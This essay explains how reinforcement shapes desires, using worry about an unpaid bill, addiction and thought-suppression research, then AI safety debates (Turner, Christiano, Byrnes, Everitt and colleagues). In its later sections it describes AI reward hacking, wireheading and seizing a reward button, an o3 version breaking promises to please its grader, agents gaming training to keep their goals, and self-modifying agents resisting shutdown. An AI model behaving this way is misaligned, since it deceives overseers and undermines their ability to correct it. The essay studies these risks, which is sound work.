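Both accounts have trouble explaining worry. Byrnes himself gives the example of a parent whose child is out past curfew and who keeps having horrible thoughts, imagining an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. He attributes this to involuntary attention, which, like an itch, keeps the mind on a subject regardless of reward. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test. The theory can explain both a person who lies awake over a bill and one who forgets it, but it can't predict which will happen without an independent way to tell which kind of attention is in control.

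### One bad attempt

Some arithmetic shows how little it takes to establish the habit. Suppose that starting to think about the bill costs 1 at once, in discomfort. Owen then has to open the envelope, find his bank details and pay, and the payment saves him 5 in late fees and trouble. He discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a benefit three steps away counts for 0.9³, or 0.729, of its full amount. The value of starting, if he goes through with it, is

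−1 + 0.729 × 5 = +2.645

Not thinking about the bill is worth 0 in this example, so he ought to think about it.

Now put a simple model-free agent in his place, with a learning rate of 0.5 and all its estimates at 0. It starts to think about the bill, feels the discomfort and gives up. It has received −1 and estimates the rest of the task at 0, so its new estimate for starting is

0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = −0.5

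If the agent always takes the option with the higher estimate, it will now choose not thinking, at 0, over thinking, at −0.5. It will do the same every day after that, because only another attempt could change the estimate. The agent was right that starting is unpleasant, but it mistakenly assigned 0 to the later steps, which it has never tried.

A late fee comes weeks after the mornings that led to it, usually just after another envelope arrives. An agent that learns from what came just before will therefore learn to dislike envelopes even more. If it instead counted the fees against its habit of not thinking, its estimate for not thinking would eventually fall below −0.5, and the fees would correct the habit.

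### Ways out

Exploration, the occasional random choice that let the earlier agent discover activity B, might help here too, but only if the agent keeps thinking about the bill once it starts. At the same rate of exploration, it would start once in every twenty opportunities. If it gives up again each time, the estimate falls to −0.75, then to −0.875, and gradually approaches −1, so short, abandoned attempts make the agent avoid the bill more strongly.

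After it starts, the agent has to get through three more steps to make a payment. At each of these steps, its estimates for continuing and stopping are both 0, so suppose it continues half the time. Then one start in eight ends in a payment, and the first payment comes after 160 opportunities on average.

Even then, the simple learning rule carries the improvement back only one step per payment. The first payment raises the estimate for paying, the second raises the estimate for finding the bank details, and so on. Meanwhile, the estimate for starting keeps falling. If that estimate begins at −0.5 and the agent then pays six bills in a row, it goes to −0.75, −0.88, −0.94, −0.74, −0.30 and finally +0.26. Someone would have to make the agent pay six bills before it started on a seventh by itself.

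The agent would learn much faster if credit for the payment went directly to the step that began it. Suppose the agent waits until the end and then closes half the gap between its estimate for starting and the full discounted result of 2.645. One payment raises the estimate from −0.5 to about 1.07. A person can do something similar after paying by recalling how he began and noticing that the whole task took ten minutes from when he opened the drawer.

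Planning looks like a better remedy still, but it helps only if something other than the agent's model-free estimates starts it. An agent with a model of how bills work can compute the +2.645 without any trials, but doing so requires thinking about the bill. In the hybrid design that Herd and colleagues proposed, the agent uses model-free estimates to choose its thoughts, so it would never begin the calculation that shows thinking about the bill is worthwhile. A friend's question could start it, or a rule that Owen opens all his post on Saturdays. He can adopt a rule like that in a good month, when the drawer is empty and thinking about post in general doesn't hurt.

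Byrnes recommends making it less painful to be wrong and attaching good feelings to the habit of checking. Suppose Owen takes some pride in being someone who faces his post, and feels that pride as soon as he starts. If the pride is worth 1.5, starting gives +0.5 overall, and two starts raise the estimate from −0.5 to 0.25, even if he abandons both. Byrnes also notes that most people don't deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because if they are wrong they soon get wet. People develop habits of checking fairly easily when they feel their mistakes quickly, but a dentist's bill can take months to cause trouble.

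### When the evidence comes and doesn't help

Owen's estimate stays wrong because he gets no evidence. People can also get plenty of evidence and learn nothing from it. Alexander (2021) calls this a *trapped prior*, where a prior is what someone expects before seeing the evidence. His main example is someone with a phobia of dogs, who could spend all day in a room with a friendly dog and come out more afraid.

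The explanation is that experience blends what happens with what the person expected. Suppose a woman expects a meeting with a dog to be worth −8, but the dog just lies there wagging its tail, which is worth +2. If her experience is 90% expectation and 10% what the dog does, the meeting feels like −7. That is a little better than she expected, so with blending alone she would still learn, but slowly. Something else must happen for her expectation to stay the same or get worse. She might be too afraid to notice what the dog does, in which case the meeting feels like −8 and she learns nothing. Or she might panic, and if panicking makes the meeting worse by 3, it feels like −10 and she expects worse next time.

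This is why therapists tend to begin with something too mild to set off the panic, such as a photograph of a dog. It also complicates the advice to make Owen go through a payment. One small bill would be a better start than five envelopes in one evening, because if a friend forces him to open all five and he panics, he may remember only the panic.

### Pruning and suppression

Nobody can think everything through, so a habit of dropping thoughts isn't a fault in itself. A chess player who considered every legal reply to every move would run out of time in the opening. Researchers call the useful version *pruning*, because the possible sequences of choices form a tree and the planner cuts off branches that don't look worth following.

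Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied how people plan ahead in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, a later paper, describes the task. Participants moved among six states by pressing one of two keys in each, and they first learned where every key led. Each move then brought a known gain or loss. On every trial, participants had to make a set number of moves, from two to eight, and earn as much as possible. The number of possible sequences rises from 4 with two moves to 256 with eight.

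Participants stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as it ran into a large loss. This saves a lot of work. With eight moves, if the first press of one key leads to a large loss, stopping there rules out 128 sequences. But participants did this even when the largest gains came after the loss, which made stopping "overwhelmingly counterproductive". Dislike of losses couldn't fully explain the pattern. Owen's bill has the same structure, with a cost first and a larger benefit later.

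Huys and colleagues call this pruning Pavlovian, meaning that the loss triggers it as a reflex. Their experiment is good evidence that the prospect of something bad can make someone stop a line of thought early, against their own interest. It is weaker evidence for the whole story about Owen, in which a person gradually learns from discomfort to avoid a subject for months.

We can tell useful pruning from suppression by giving the person a reason to think the dropped thought is worth having, without making it more unpleasant, and seeing whether they act on it. If they do, we can check whether the result changes what they do next time. Owen's sister throws away catalogues unopened. If a neighbour mentions that one of them contained a refund cheque, she goes through the recycling and afterwards looks twice at envelopes from that company, which shows she was pruning. If someone tells Owen that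 his dentist takes a third off any bill paid by Friday, he says that's good to know and changes the subject. Suppose his sister then sits down with him and he pays the bill easily. If he still puts the next envelope in the drawer, his habit isn't changing in response to evidence, which is a sign of suppression.

The test works only if the news is good. A warning about bailiffs gives Owen more reason to look at the bill, but it also makes the bill more frightening, so he might refuse to look because of the extra fear. And a single refusal may mean only that he doubts the news.

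People will find this test hard to run on themselves, because it starts with a thought they don't have. Owen could list the subjects he would rather not think about, draw one from a hat each week and think about it for ten minutes. If most of them turn out to have been worth the time, he is dropping too much. The method can't catch a subject he never lists, and Ines would never have listed the corrections.

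### Experiments on unwanted thoughts

Scientific American's *How to Stop Unwanted Thoughts* describes the most famous experiment on trying not to think about something, from the mid-1980s. Researchers asked people to avoid thinking of a white bear for five minutes and to ring a bell whenever they did. On average, participants rang the bell more than once a minute. When the researchers later told them to think of white bears, they thought of them more often than a control group that had never tried to stop.

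This rebound is unreliable. If it were a general law, ugh fields could hardly exist, because the person would keep thinking about the bill. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reviews three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. All three found a small to medium rebound, but between 18% and 46% of the individual results went the other way, and in one of the three the rebound was no longer statistically significant after a correction for bias from small studies. While people are trying to suppress a thought, they usually have it less often than others do, unless they are also busy with a demanding task.

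A second method, the *think/no-think task*, gives clearer results. Scientific American reports that in the first such study, the psychologists Michael Anderson and Collin Green taught 32 students 40 pairs of words, such as "needle" and "doctor". They then showed the students the first word of a pair and told them either to recall its partner or to keep it out of mind. The more often the students suppressed a word, the worse they remembered it. Later versions compare the suppressed words with baseline words, which participants learned but neither recalled nor suppressed in the middle phase.

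Suppressing a word makes people modestly less likely to recall it later. Participants recalled 83.2% of baseline words and 74.9% of suppressed ones in *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?*, 95% and 89.7% in *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, and 87% and 82.5% in *Preventing a Thought from Coming to Mind Elicits Increased Right Frontal Beta*. A guide to the method, *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, gives 7–10% as the typical difference, so two of these three results are smaller than usual. The guide also cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies that found a difference of 0.66 standard deviations in healthy people who suppressed a word directly, without substituting another thought. It calls that large, but Niczyporuk, who considers two meta-analyses together, calls the effect small to moderate.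 Some laboratories have failed to find the effect, and a multi-site replication project is under way.

Brain imaging suggests that people stop a thought much as they stop a movement. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, where Anderson now works, the right prefrontal cortex interrupts the hippocampus, which retrieves memories. *Preventing a Thought from Coming to Mind* found that stopping a thought increases the same right frontal brain rhythm as stopping an action. These findings fit the idea that thoughts are in some respects actions, and the story about Owen depends on that idea.

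It doesn't show that reinforcement suppressed any of those thoughts. The students kept "doctor" out of mind because an experimenter told them to. Nair and Reddy (2026), in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, classify this kind of forgetting by its explicit intention to suppress, which Owen doesn't have. Niczyporuk counts only deliberate attempts as suppression and excludes avoiding situations that might bring on a thought, which is most of what Owen does.

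In a direct test, researchers would make something mildly unpleasant happen whenever participants thought about one topic, without mentioning suppression, and measure whether the topic came up less often in the following weeks. They would also have to check that participants weren't avoiding it on purpose.

Participants get better at suppression with practice, and according to the MRC unit, those who practised it felt less anxious when something later reminded them of the content. If suppression brings relief, that relief could reinforce it, and a deliberate act might become a habit. People can also lose memories without trying to. Nair and Reddy describe an experiment in which participants watched a plane crash in virtual reality and some then falsely denied having seen certain details. A week later, those participants remembered less of what they had seen. But neither this experiment nor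 the word-pair experiments show reinforcement. For now, the experiments support deliberate control, and the reinforcement account remains a plausible extension of them.

Clinical practice offers some indirect support. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder with exposure, in which patients deliberately confront what they have been avoiding. Niczyporuk explains that avoidance keeps patients from finding out whether their fears are accurate and from getting used to them. The simple agent has the first problem, since it can't correct an estimate it never tests.

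But suppression sometimes seems to help people. Scientific American reports that after the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, the neuroscientist Pierre Gagnepain and his colleagues tested 102 survivors, 55 of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder. The survivors without the disorder were better at suppressing memories. We can't tell from the study whether that skill protected them or whether the disorder had damaged it in the others. A survivor who stops reliving the attack may have nothing left to do about it, whereas Owen still has to pay his dentist after he stops thinking about the bill.

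### Whether Owen's goals changed

Owen still cares about paying the bill, although his choices alone suggest that his goals changed. In January he would have paid it, and by March he will do almost anything else first, so the ranking that best fits his behaviour has reversed. Suppose his sister opens the envelope, lays the bill on the table and hands him his phone. He pays, and he's glad he did. She gave him no argument or reward for paying, and only did the part he couldn't begin. If he had stopped caring about his debts, he would still have left the bill unpaid after she helped.

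So Owen kept his goal but lost access to the thoughts that would have helped him achieve it. The word-pair experiments are a small parallel. Niczyporuk notes that people kept forgetting suppressed words even when researchers paid them for each word they recalled. Presumably they wanted the money, but wanting it didn't bring the words back. Byrnes makes a similar point about arguments that threaten a favourite belief. A person may wish he wanted to engage with them, but his reluctance will still influence what he does.

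Owen didn't reason his way into this change, and he can no longer think about the unpaid bill. In one way, this leaves him worse off than the agent that came to prefer activity B, even though his goal survived. Thinking can't be relied on to correct a person's values on a subject they don't start thinking about. Asking Owen what he cares about wouldn't reveal the problem either, because he would still give the right answers.

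If Owen goes on like this for years, he may lose the goal as well. People look for explanations of what they do. The former believer, for example, kept helping the poor and found new reasons for it. Owen may conclude that he isn't the kind of person who worries about money, grow fond of the idea, and shrug when his sister opens the next envelope. By then his goals really would have changed, and he might sincerely approve of the change without ever having considered it.

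## The drug tried once

Owen's avoidance built up over many mornings, but he still wanted to pay the bill. A very large reward can change what an agent wants much faster. Writers on AI safety often use the example of an addictive drug. Someone who doesn't want the drug takes it once, finds it overwhelmingly pleasant, and wants it from then on. The change is drastic, but most people can foresee it and avoid it by never taking the drug.

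### One dose, step by step

Tomas plays the violin every evening. For now, we model him as a simple model-free agent, like the one that came to prefer activity B, with a learning rate of 0.2. He correctly estimates the reward of an evening of practice at 5. He has never taken the drug, and he estimates the reward of an evening on it at −2 because the idea repels him. The actual reward is 40.

1. Left to his estimates, Tomas would practise for ever, since 5 is more than −2. Something else has to bring about the first dose, such as a dare or a random choice.
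2. He takes the drug and receives 40. The prediction error is 40 − (−2) = 42.
3. His estimate for the drug goes up by 0.2 × 42 = 8.4, to 6.4.
4. The next evening he compares 6.4 with 5 and takes the drug again. That brings the estimate to 13.1, and a third dose brings it to 18.5.

His estimate for practice is still 5, so he hasn't lost interest in the violin. He would play it tomorrow if he couldn't get the drug.

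The earlier agent needed six tries to prefer B, but Tomas needed only one because the reward was so large. At his learning rate, any reward above 33 would have been enough. At a rate of 0.1, one dose would have left his estimate of the drug's value at 2.2, and he would have gone back to practising. A second dose would have raised the estimate to about 6. Real addiction involves tolerance and withdrawal, which this arithmetic leaves out.

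As with B, it is hard to say whether Tomas's goals changed, but either way he weighed no reasons. Unlike Owen with his bill, a person in Tomas's place could still think about what had happened, but he would do so as someone who wants the drug.

### Refusing the first dose

None of this settles whether Tomas takes the drug in the first place. Suppose that he can plan. He has seen what happens to people who try it, and he predicts that if he takes it tonight, he will take it on 90 of the next 99 evenings and practise on the other 9. He scores both courses by what he wants now:

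refuse: 100 × 5 = 500

accept: −2 + 9 × 5 + 90 × (−2) = −137

So he refuses. He knows he would be delighted with those 90 evenings once he was having them, but he gives that no weight, just as Gandhi gave no weight to how happy he would be as a killer.

A critic in the online discussion of Alex Turner's work on reward finds this combination of abilities bizarre. The critic argues that if an agent can foresee how a reward will change it, it can also foresee the reward, and any sensible planner would go and get it. The critic expects that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, would do that. If Tomas added up predicted reward instead of asking what he wants, accepting would score 40 + 9 × 5 + 90 × 40 = 3,685 and refusing would score 500. The critic is probably right about programs that score their plans this way, and foresight makes such programs more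 likely to take the drug.

Tomas is safe only if he judges his plans by his present desires. Byrnes thinks human brains work roughly like this, and future AI systems may too. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two learning processes that run side by side. One learns about the world, and the other adjusts desires when reward arrives. If someone tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, you update your beliefs without changing your desires. Tomas can likewise read that the drug is more rewarding than anything he has ever done, and believe it, without starting to want it.

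An earlier essay by Byrnes, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, adds that an agent of this kind can't consult its reward function about hypothetical cases. It learns what is rewarding only by receiving rewards, so the drug's reward can't shape its desires until it takes the drug. Byrnes says he has never smoked because he doesn't want to get addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". An agent does this when it avoids some situations it has never been in so that its desires stay as they are.

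Byrnes takes the same view of wireheading. An agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever a button is pressed will probably come to want the button pressed, and may seize control of it. Shorting the wire that connects the button to the reward would give the same reward, but the agent may know this and still not want to do it. If it did short the wire once, its value function would update and it would want to do it again. Byrnes sees wireheading as an attractor, like addiction, but the agent judges it beforehand with a value function that hasn't yet changed. An agent that loves the button would have reason not to short the wire, because doing so would wreck the button and stop the agent from caring about it.

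Someone who debated this with Byrnes thought the arrangement was too delicate. They argued that a dim agent would be satisfied with videos of the button, a brighter one would want the real button, and one slightly brighter than that might follow the wire to its own reward circuit. Byrnes answered that videos bring no reward, so an agent that keeps learning would lose interest in them. That answers the objection about videos, but it relies on the agent's desires continuing to change with reward, which is also why shorting the wire even once is so dangerous.

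### Turner's account of what reward does

Turner argued in 2022 that agents trained by reinforcement learning do not, in general, aim at reward. He mainly disputed the assumption that they will want reward more or less by definition. He had in mind policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, without the table of estimates, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

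One of his examples is an evening out for pizza. You take a bite, and the taste sets off a reward in your brain. Your brain then has to work out which thoughts and decisions led to the reward, a step known as credit assignment, and strengthen them. They might include the thought that it will be fun to see your friends, the knowledge that the pizza place is nearby, and the routine of lifting a slice to your mouth. Few of these are about reward. After many such evenings, you like seeing friends and eating pizza. If you had gone out thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, your brain would have strengthened that thought too, and you would have become a little more interested in reward for its own sake.

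Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot later works out that the button changes its thinking. By then it wants rubbish in bins, and pressing the button itself would only teach it to press the button. Turner sees no reason why the robot would want that, and some reason why it wouldn't, since a robot that only pressed buttons would leave the rubbish where it was.

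The essay is part of shard theory, which holds that reinforcement builds up many partly separate influences on decisions, called shards. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. Tomas might have one shard for music, one for his friends and one for sleep. Shards make him more or less likely to choose a plan, so the effect of a new shard formed by a single reward can be offset by older, stronger ones.

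Textbook theorems seem to contradict this, because they guarantee that certain learning algorithms find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying everything. If a drug on the other side of the world gave such an agent an enormous reward, the drug's value would spread back step by step to wherever the agent was, and the agent would set off to get it. No real agent explores like that. Byrnes points out that an agent that tried every action would eventually drop an anvil on its own head. An agent sensible enough to avoid that can also avoid the drug.

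In the discussion, Turner describes an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If the agent cares about raspberries and understands how it learns, it can foresee that getting one blueberry would start to turn it into an agent that looks for blueberries, so it can stay out of the maze. Training can only update the agent based on what it does, so the blueberry never affects the agent.

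Turner grants that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. But he claims reward is unlikely to become the main thing an agent wants.

### Does training favour agents that aim at reward?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that training will tend to produce such agents anyway. He argued that a system that understands the world well will usually score higher by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to do the task, and training selects for high scores. He added that humans are weak evidence for Turner's view, since human brains probably use much more than reinforcement learning.

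A small advantage can have a large effect over a long training run. Suppose an agent sometimes aims at the task and sometimes at reward, and each round of training multiplies the odds of aiming at reward by 1.02 because doing so earns slightly more reward. Odds that start at 1 to 1,000 become even after about 350 rounds, but odds that start at zero stay there. Turner, in effect, replies that the odds start close to zero. An agent in a maze has to represent exits and walls to turn the right way, so training strengthens those representations. It has no comparable need to represent the place in computer memory where its reward is stored.

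Christiano had anticipated something like this. He argued that GPT-3 presumably began with crude statistics about words and still came to represent what words mean, so training can evidently build kinds of thinking that weren't there before. Turner agrees, but he points out that a language model learns from text that shows it the right answer, whereas a reinforcement learner learns only from what it happens to try. He adds that many trained agents miss rewards they could have had, and he uses the same analogy with evolution as *Utility ≠ Reward*.

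Byrnes defends a weaker claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* aim at reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives one of his reasons, which he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that candy predicts a certain reward. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. By then candy already predicts it correctly, so the prediction error is zero and the signals gain no appeal, whatever the learning rate. He expects most people to have at most a weak wireheading drive, meaning they would like more reward, all else being equal, but care about other things too.

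The same rule shows where Christiano's objection is strongest. Suppose that human graders give slightly higher marks to answers that merely look good. An agent that predicts its marks from the quality of its work will keep making small prediction errors, which it could eliminate by thinking about the graders. Christiano argued in the discussion that avoiding unusual situations protects an agent only if reward and task match almost perfectly everywhere else, and that in practice small gaps are common. Byrnes answered that other features of training could outweigh this effect, which is true but not very reassuring. The objection seems strong for small, constant gaps, which an agent can't avoid, and weak for something like the drug, which Tomas can stay away from.

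Turner later acknowledged that language models also weaken one of his premises. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have already been trained on text about rewards and about AI systems that seek them, so the odds in the example above no longer start near zero. He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not by itself produce a system that reliably prefers reward to doing the task and tries to influence the reward signal.

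*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports evidence that fits Christiano's expectation better. The researchers studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained the model on documents they had written to change its beliefs about its grader. Then they put it in a situation where it could complete a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said the grader rewarded honesty.

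The researchers changed only what the model believed about the grader, so the 78-point difference can't come from the model using the word "reward" loosely in its reasoning or repeating what it has read about AI systems. The model might still have wanted high marks as a means to something else, and breaking a promise in order to please a grader isn't the same as tampering with the marks. But the result is hard to explain if the model mainly cares about the task or about honesty.

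### Learning what the drug does

Tomas refused the drug because he predicted a change in himself. An agent can also reject a reward after trying it, without suspecting that its values are at risk. Peli Grietzer's example of taking ketamine before studying mathematics shows how.

The student in the example enjoys the evening, but his work goes terribly. Beforehand, his attachment to mathematics gave him no reason to refuse, because he didn't know what ketamine would do to his work. Now he knows, so he turns the drug down the next time someone offers it.

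Suppose that the good evening adds 0.5 to the appeal of ketamine, and that his attachment to mathematics subtracts 4 from the appeal of anything he expects to ruin an evening's work. Both contributions to ketamine's appeal were 0 before the first dose, and afterwards they total 0.5 − 4 = −3.5. He would need eight more such evenings to bring the total above zero, but he won't have them, because he now refuses the drug. A single evening was enough to teach him that ketamine ruins his work, whereas reinforcement works in small steps. One reader concluded that an agent's predictions can change faster than reward changes its habits.

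The student needs an established motive, a fair picture of what the drug did, and a reward that isn't too strong. He doesn't need a theory of value drift, or even the idea that he has values. His attachment to mathematics would have lost to the 8.4 that Tomas's drug added in one dose. It also wouldn't have helped if ketamine had made bad mathematics look brilliant, because he would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the drug. Some changes never damage anything the agent is watching. None of Ines's shorter, sharper videos spoiled an evening's work, so no strong motive ever counted against the next one.

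Grietzer proposed testing the idea in a game that rewards an agent for jumping high. Once the agent has learned to play, it finds green potions that make it jump less high but multiply its reward by enough to give it more reward overall. If the agent tries them and then avoids them, its attachment to jumping has outweighed the extra reward. Grietzer thought this likely, but allowed that the outcome could depend on whether the agent discovered what the potions do before reinforcement made it favour them. Red potions would make the agent jump higher but reduce its reward. Learning about those first might push the agent to form a concept of reward itself, and so to treat the green potions more like a reward maximiser would. Grietzer had not yet run the experiment when a reader asked about the results.

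Turner thinks people may learn a more general caution in a similar way. Noticing that your values have gone wrong is unpleasant, and you could learn from that to try new things only if they don't seem likely to corrupt you. That might be why he is curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime. He isn't very confident of this, and it works only for people who notice that their values have gone wrong.

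### Too much updating or too little

If one dose can undo years of devotion to music, switching off the process that updates an agent's desires once they are good might protect them. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is largely about why this is harder than it sounds. Byrnes uses "sculpting" to mean the way reward shapes desires, and he sees dangers in both too much and too little of it.

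When reward shapes an agent's desires too much, they come to fit the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes. Byrnes imagines an AI system whose reward depends partly on human feedback. The system can get good feedback by doing good work or by kidnapping the families of the people who give the feedback. The longer it learns, the better its desires match whatever earns reward. This is reward hacking, and Byrnes counts wireheading as a special case of it. He doubts that anyone can write a reward function without such loopholes, and he expects learning algorithms to find the ones that programmers miss.

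If reward changes an agent's desires too little, whatever the agent happens to want at the time becomes permanent. Its desires may depend on which tasks came first in training, or even on the random numbers used to set it up. Byrnes calls this path-dependence, but he worries more about how old desires apply to new situations. A developer might find the concept of human flourishing inside an AI system and make it the system's strongest desire. The concept would then shift as the system learned, a problem Herd and colleagues warned about with hard-wired goals. Sooner or later the system will meet a case that fits some parts of the concept and not others, such as whether to talk an unhappy fundamentalist out of his religion. A person would consider the case from various angles and notice how each one felt. A system without human-like reactions might settle the question almost at random, or drop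 the old concept and feel nothing about the new ones.

One reader objected that people, too, get much of their morality from culture and argument rather than innate reactions. For most of history, hardly anyone objected to slavery, though many people saw it every day. The reader thought language models already reason fairly well about strange cases by drawing on what people have written. Byrnes agreed that today's language models are basically fine, and credited that to their imitation of human text. He expects reinforcement learning to matter more, and imitation less, in future systems.

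Another option would be to stop training after the agent has learned the desire its developers intended but before it learns the loopholes. Statisticians do something similar when they stop fitting a model before it fits the noise in their data. Byrnes doubts that this will work, because it assumes that the agent learns the intended desire first. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and he expects a system to learn the second rule sooner, since people get annoyed only when they catch it. Training would then have gone wrong from the first update. A commenter on the essay notes that an agent can have both problems at once, with some desires that fit the loopholes and others that apply badly to new situations, so there may be no good point at which to stop.

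Byrnes sees more promise in stopping some updates and allowing others, and he thinks human compassion may work like this. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers him worse and worse bargains that harm aliens he will never meet. The first puts a speck of dust in one alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, the being is offering to vaporise a planet of billions so that his spouse can have a bubble tea. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because just thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. On his account, people learn what suffering looks like when others are physically present, and the learning pauses when nobody is there. So they don't gradually learn to enjoy betraying their absent friends, even when they would gain from it. An AI system that is rewarded only for visible behaviour has no such protection, and it may learn that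 breaking rules is fine as long as nobody sees.

He admits he has no overall solution. Any pause that stops some updates while others continue could preserve a mistake, as a trapped prior does when it keeps someone afraid of friendly dogs.

### When foresight protects an agent

Refusing the first dose is a form of selective stopping. The agent blocks one update but keeps learning about the world and about most of what it enjoys. This works only if the change is predictable, avoidable, and hasn't already begun.

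Predicting addiction doesn't require neuroscience. As Turner notes, people knew that indulging a vice strengthens it long before they knew about reward circuits. But the agent does need a roughly accurate estimate of the risk. Suppose friends invite Tomas to a party where he would have to take the drug, and he values the whole evening at 25, which is 20 more than practice. If he became addicted, he would lose 630 over the following 99 evenings, by his present ranking. He should therefore go only if the risk of addiction is below 20/630, or about 3%. If he believes the risk is 1% when it is really 10%, he will go even if he plans carefully. Changes that build up from many tiny rewards are even harder to predict, because no single reward is as easy to recognize as a dose of a drug.

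He also has to be able to avoid the drug. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of acting at random and taking the drug, it has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a thousand steps. Developers choose the situations in which an AI system trains, so the system may be unable to avoid the ones that would change its values. Turner approved a reader's story about an agent that learns to be honest early in training, realises that tricking people would bring more approval, and avoids trickery so that it doesn't learn to like it. The story works only if trickery is several steps away from anything the agent would do by chance. Even then, the reader had doubts, because training on varied tasks rewards a habit of trying new things, which could lead towards manipulation.

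Staying away can even backfire, depending on how training works. In the discussion of Turner's essay, someone asked why an agent that loves raspberries should avoid blueberries, since under an older argument such an agent would collect them to protect its goal. Byrnes answered that the two arguments assume different kinds of learning. If reward strengthens whichever desire led to the act, eating blueberries makes the agent want blueberries, so it should abstain. If training compares whole policies by their scores and keeps the best, as evolution does, a policy that abstains will lose to one that doesn't. An agent that understood this would collect blueberries during training so that it could pursue raspberries later.

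The agent must also want to prevent the change, and some changes don't bother it. Byrnes says in his earlier essay that he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. He thinks resistance to changes of desire is a very strong default in capable agents with plans for the distant future, but not inevitable. Many people are glad that their desires have changed over the decades and attribute the change to wisdom, though he notes that a cynic would call this rationalisation.

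Finally, the agent must be able to predict what the drug will do to it before the first dose. After one evening on the drug, Tomas ranks it at 6.4 and the violin at 5. If he plans as carefully as before, he will now plan to get more of the drug, and he may try to avoid a clinic that would make him stop wanting it. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an AI system until it can predict what pressing it would do, and for the same reason keeping cocaine away from children until they can understand addiction. The advice assumes that by then the system wants something worth protecting. Deliberate incomplete exploration preserves whatever desires the agent has, so if its desires are bad, it will use the same foresight to avoid experiences that would correct them.

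## Formal agents that can rewrite their own utility functions

Tomas refused the drug because he foresaw how it would change him and judged the change by what he wanted beforehand. An agent might do only one of these. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined whether it needs both in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, which studies idealised agents that always find the best action by their own standards. Because these agents never plan poorly, any problem must come from their standards.

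At each step in the model, an agent acts and then receives an observation from its surroundings. Its history is the record of all its actions and observations so far. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects over time, multiplying by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a score of 0.6 at every step has a total value of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6, and the highest possible total is 10.

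Each action combines an ordinary move in the world with a choice of the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. An agent that picks its current function leaves itself unchanged. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next policy directly. Both versions let the agent make any change at any time, which exaggerates what real agents could do to themselves.

One example is an intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface and gets reward for legal moves and for winning. Its designers want it to look for good moves. But the interface has a bug, and the program discovers that it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every history a perfect score of 1, however it plays.

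### Three ways to judge an easier goal

Whether the program types the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Let uₜ be its present utility function and uₜ₊₁ the one it picks for the next step, and let π be its present policy and πₜ₊₁ the one it will have after the change. If h′ is the history after the next observation and E means "the expected value of", Everitt and colleagues define three ways to value an action:

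- Hedonistic: E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ V(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: E[uₜ(h′) + γ V(h′, π)]
- Realistic: E[uₜ(h′) + γ V(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

V(h′, π) is the value of continuing from h′ with policy π, computed by the same rule. The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores the whole future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but expects the modified policy to choose its future actions.

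Suppose that the chess program averages 0.6 per step by its original function while it cares about winning. If it types the command, it will make one more good move and then play carelessly, which averages 0.1 by the original function. With γ at 0.9, the three agents calculate as follows:

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the easier goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
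| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value by rewriting its utility function to give every outcome a perfect score. It may then stop caring whether anyone switches it off, or it may care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores. The paper treats the second possibility as the main concern, because such an agent could be hard to stop.

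The ignorant agent doesn't want an easier goal, but it sees no harm in one. It expects to play just as well after the change, so it might type the command by accident or damage its own hardware. Designers could easily build such an agent by treating it as separate from the world it acts on.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. The "if" part is a theorem about realistic agents. The "only if" part is looser, because it rests on showing that the other two kinds of agent can behave arbitrarily badly while maximizing their value functions. An ignorant agent might still keep its goal by luck, but its designers couldn't rely on that.

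### Why the realistic agent's successors keep its standards

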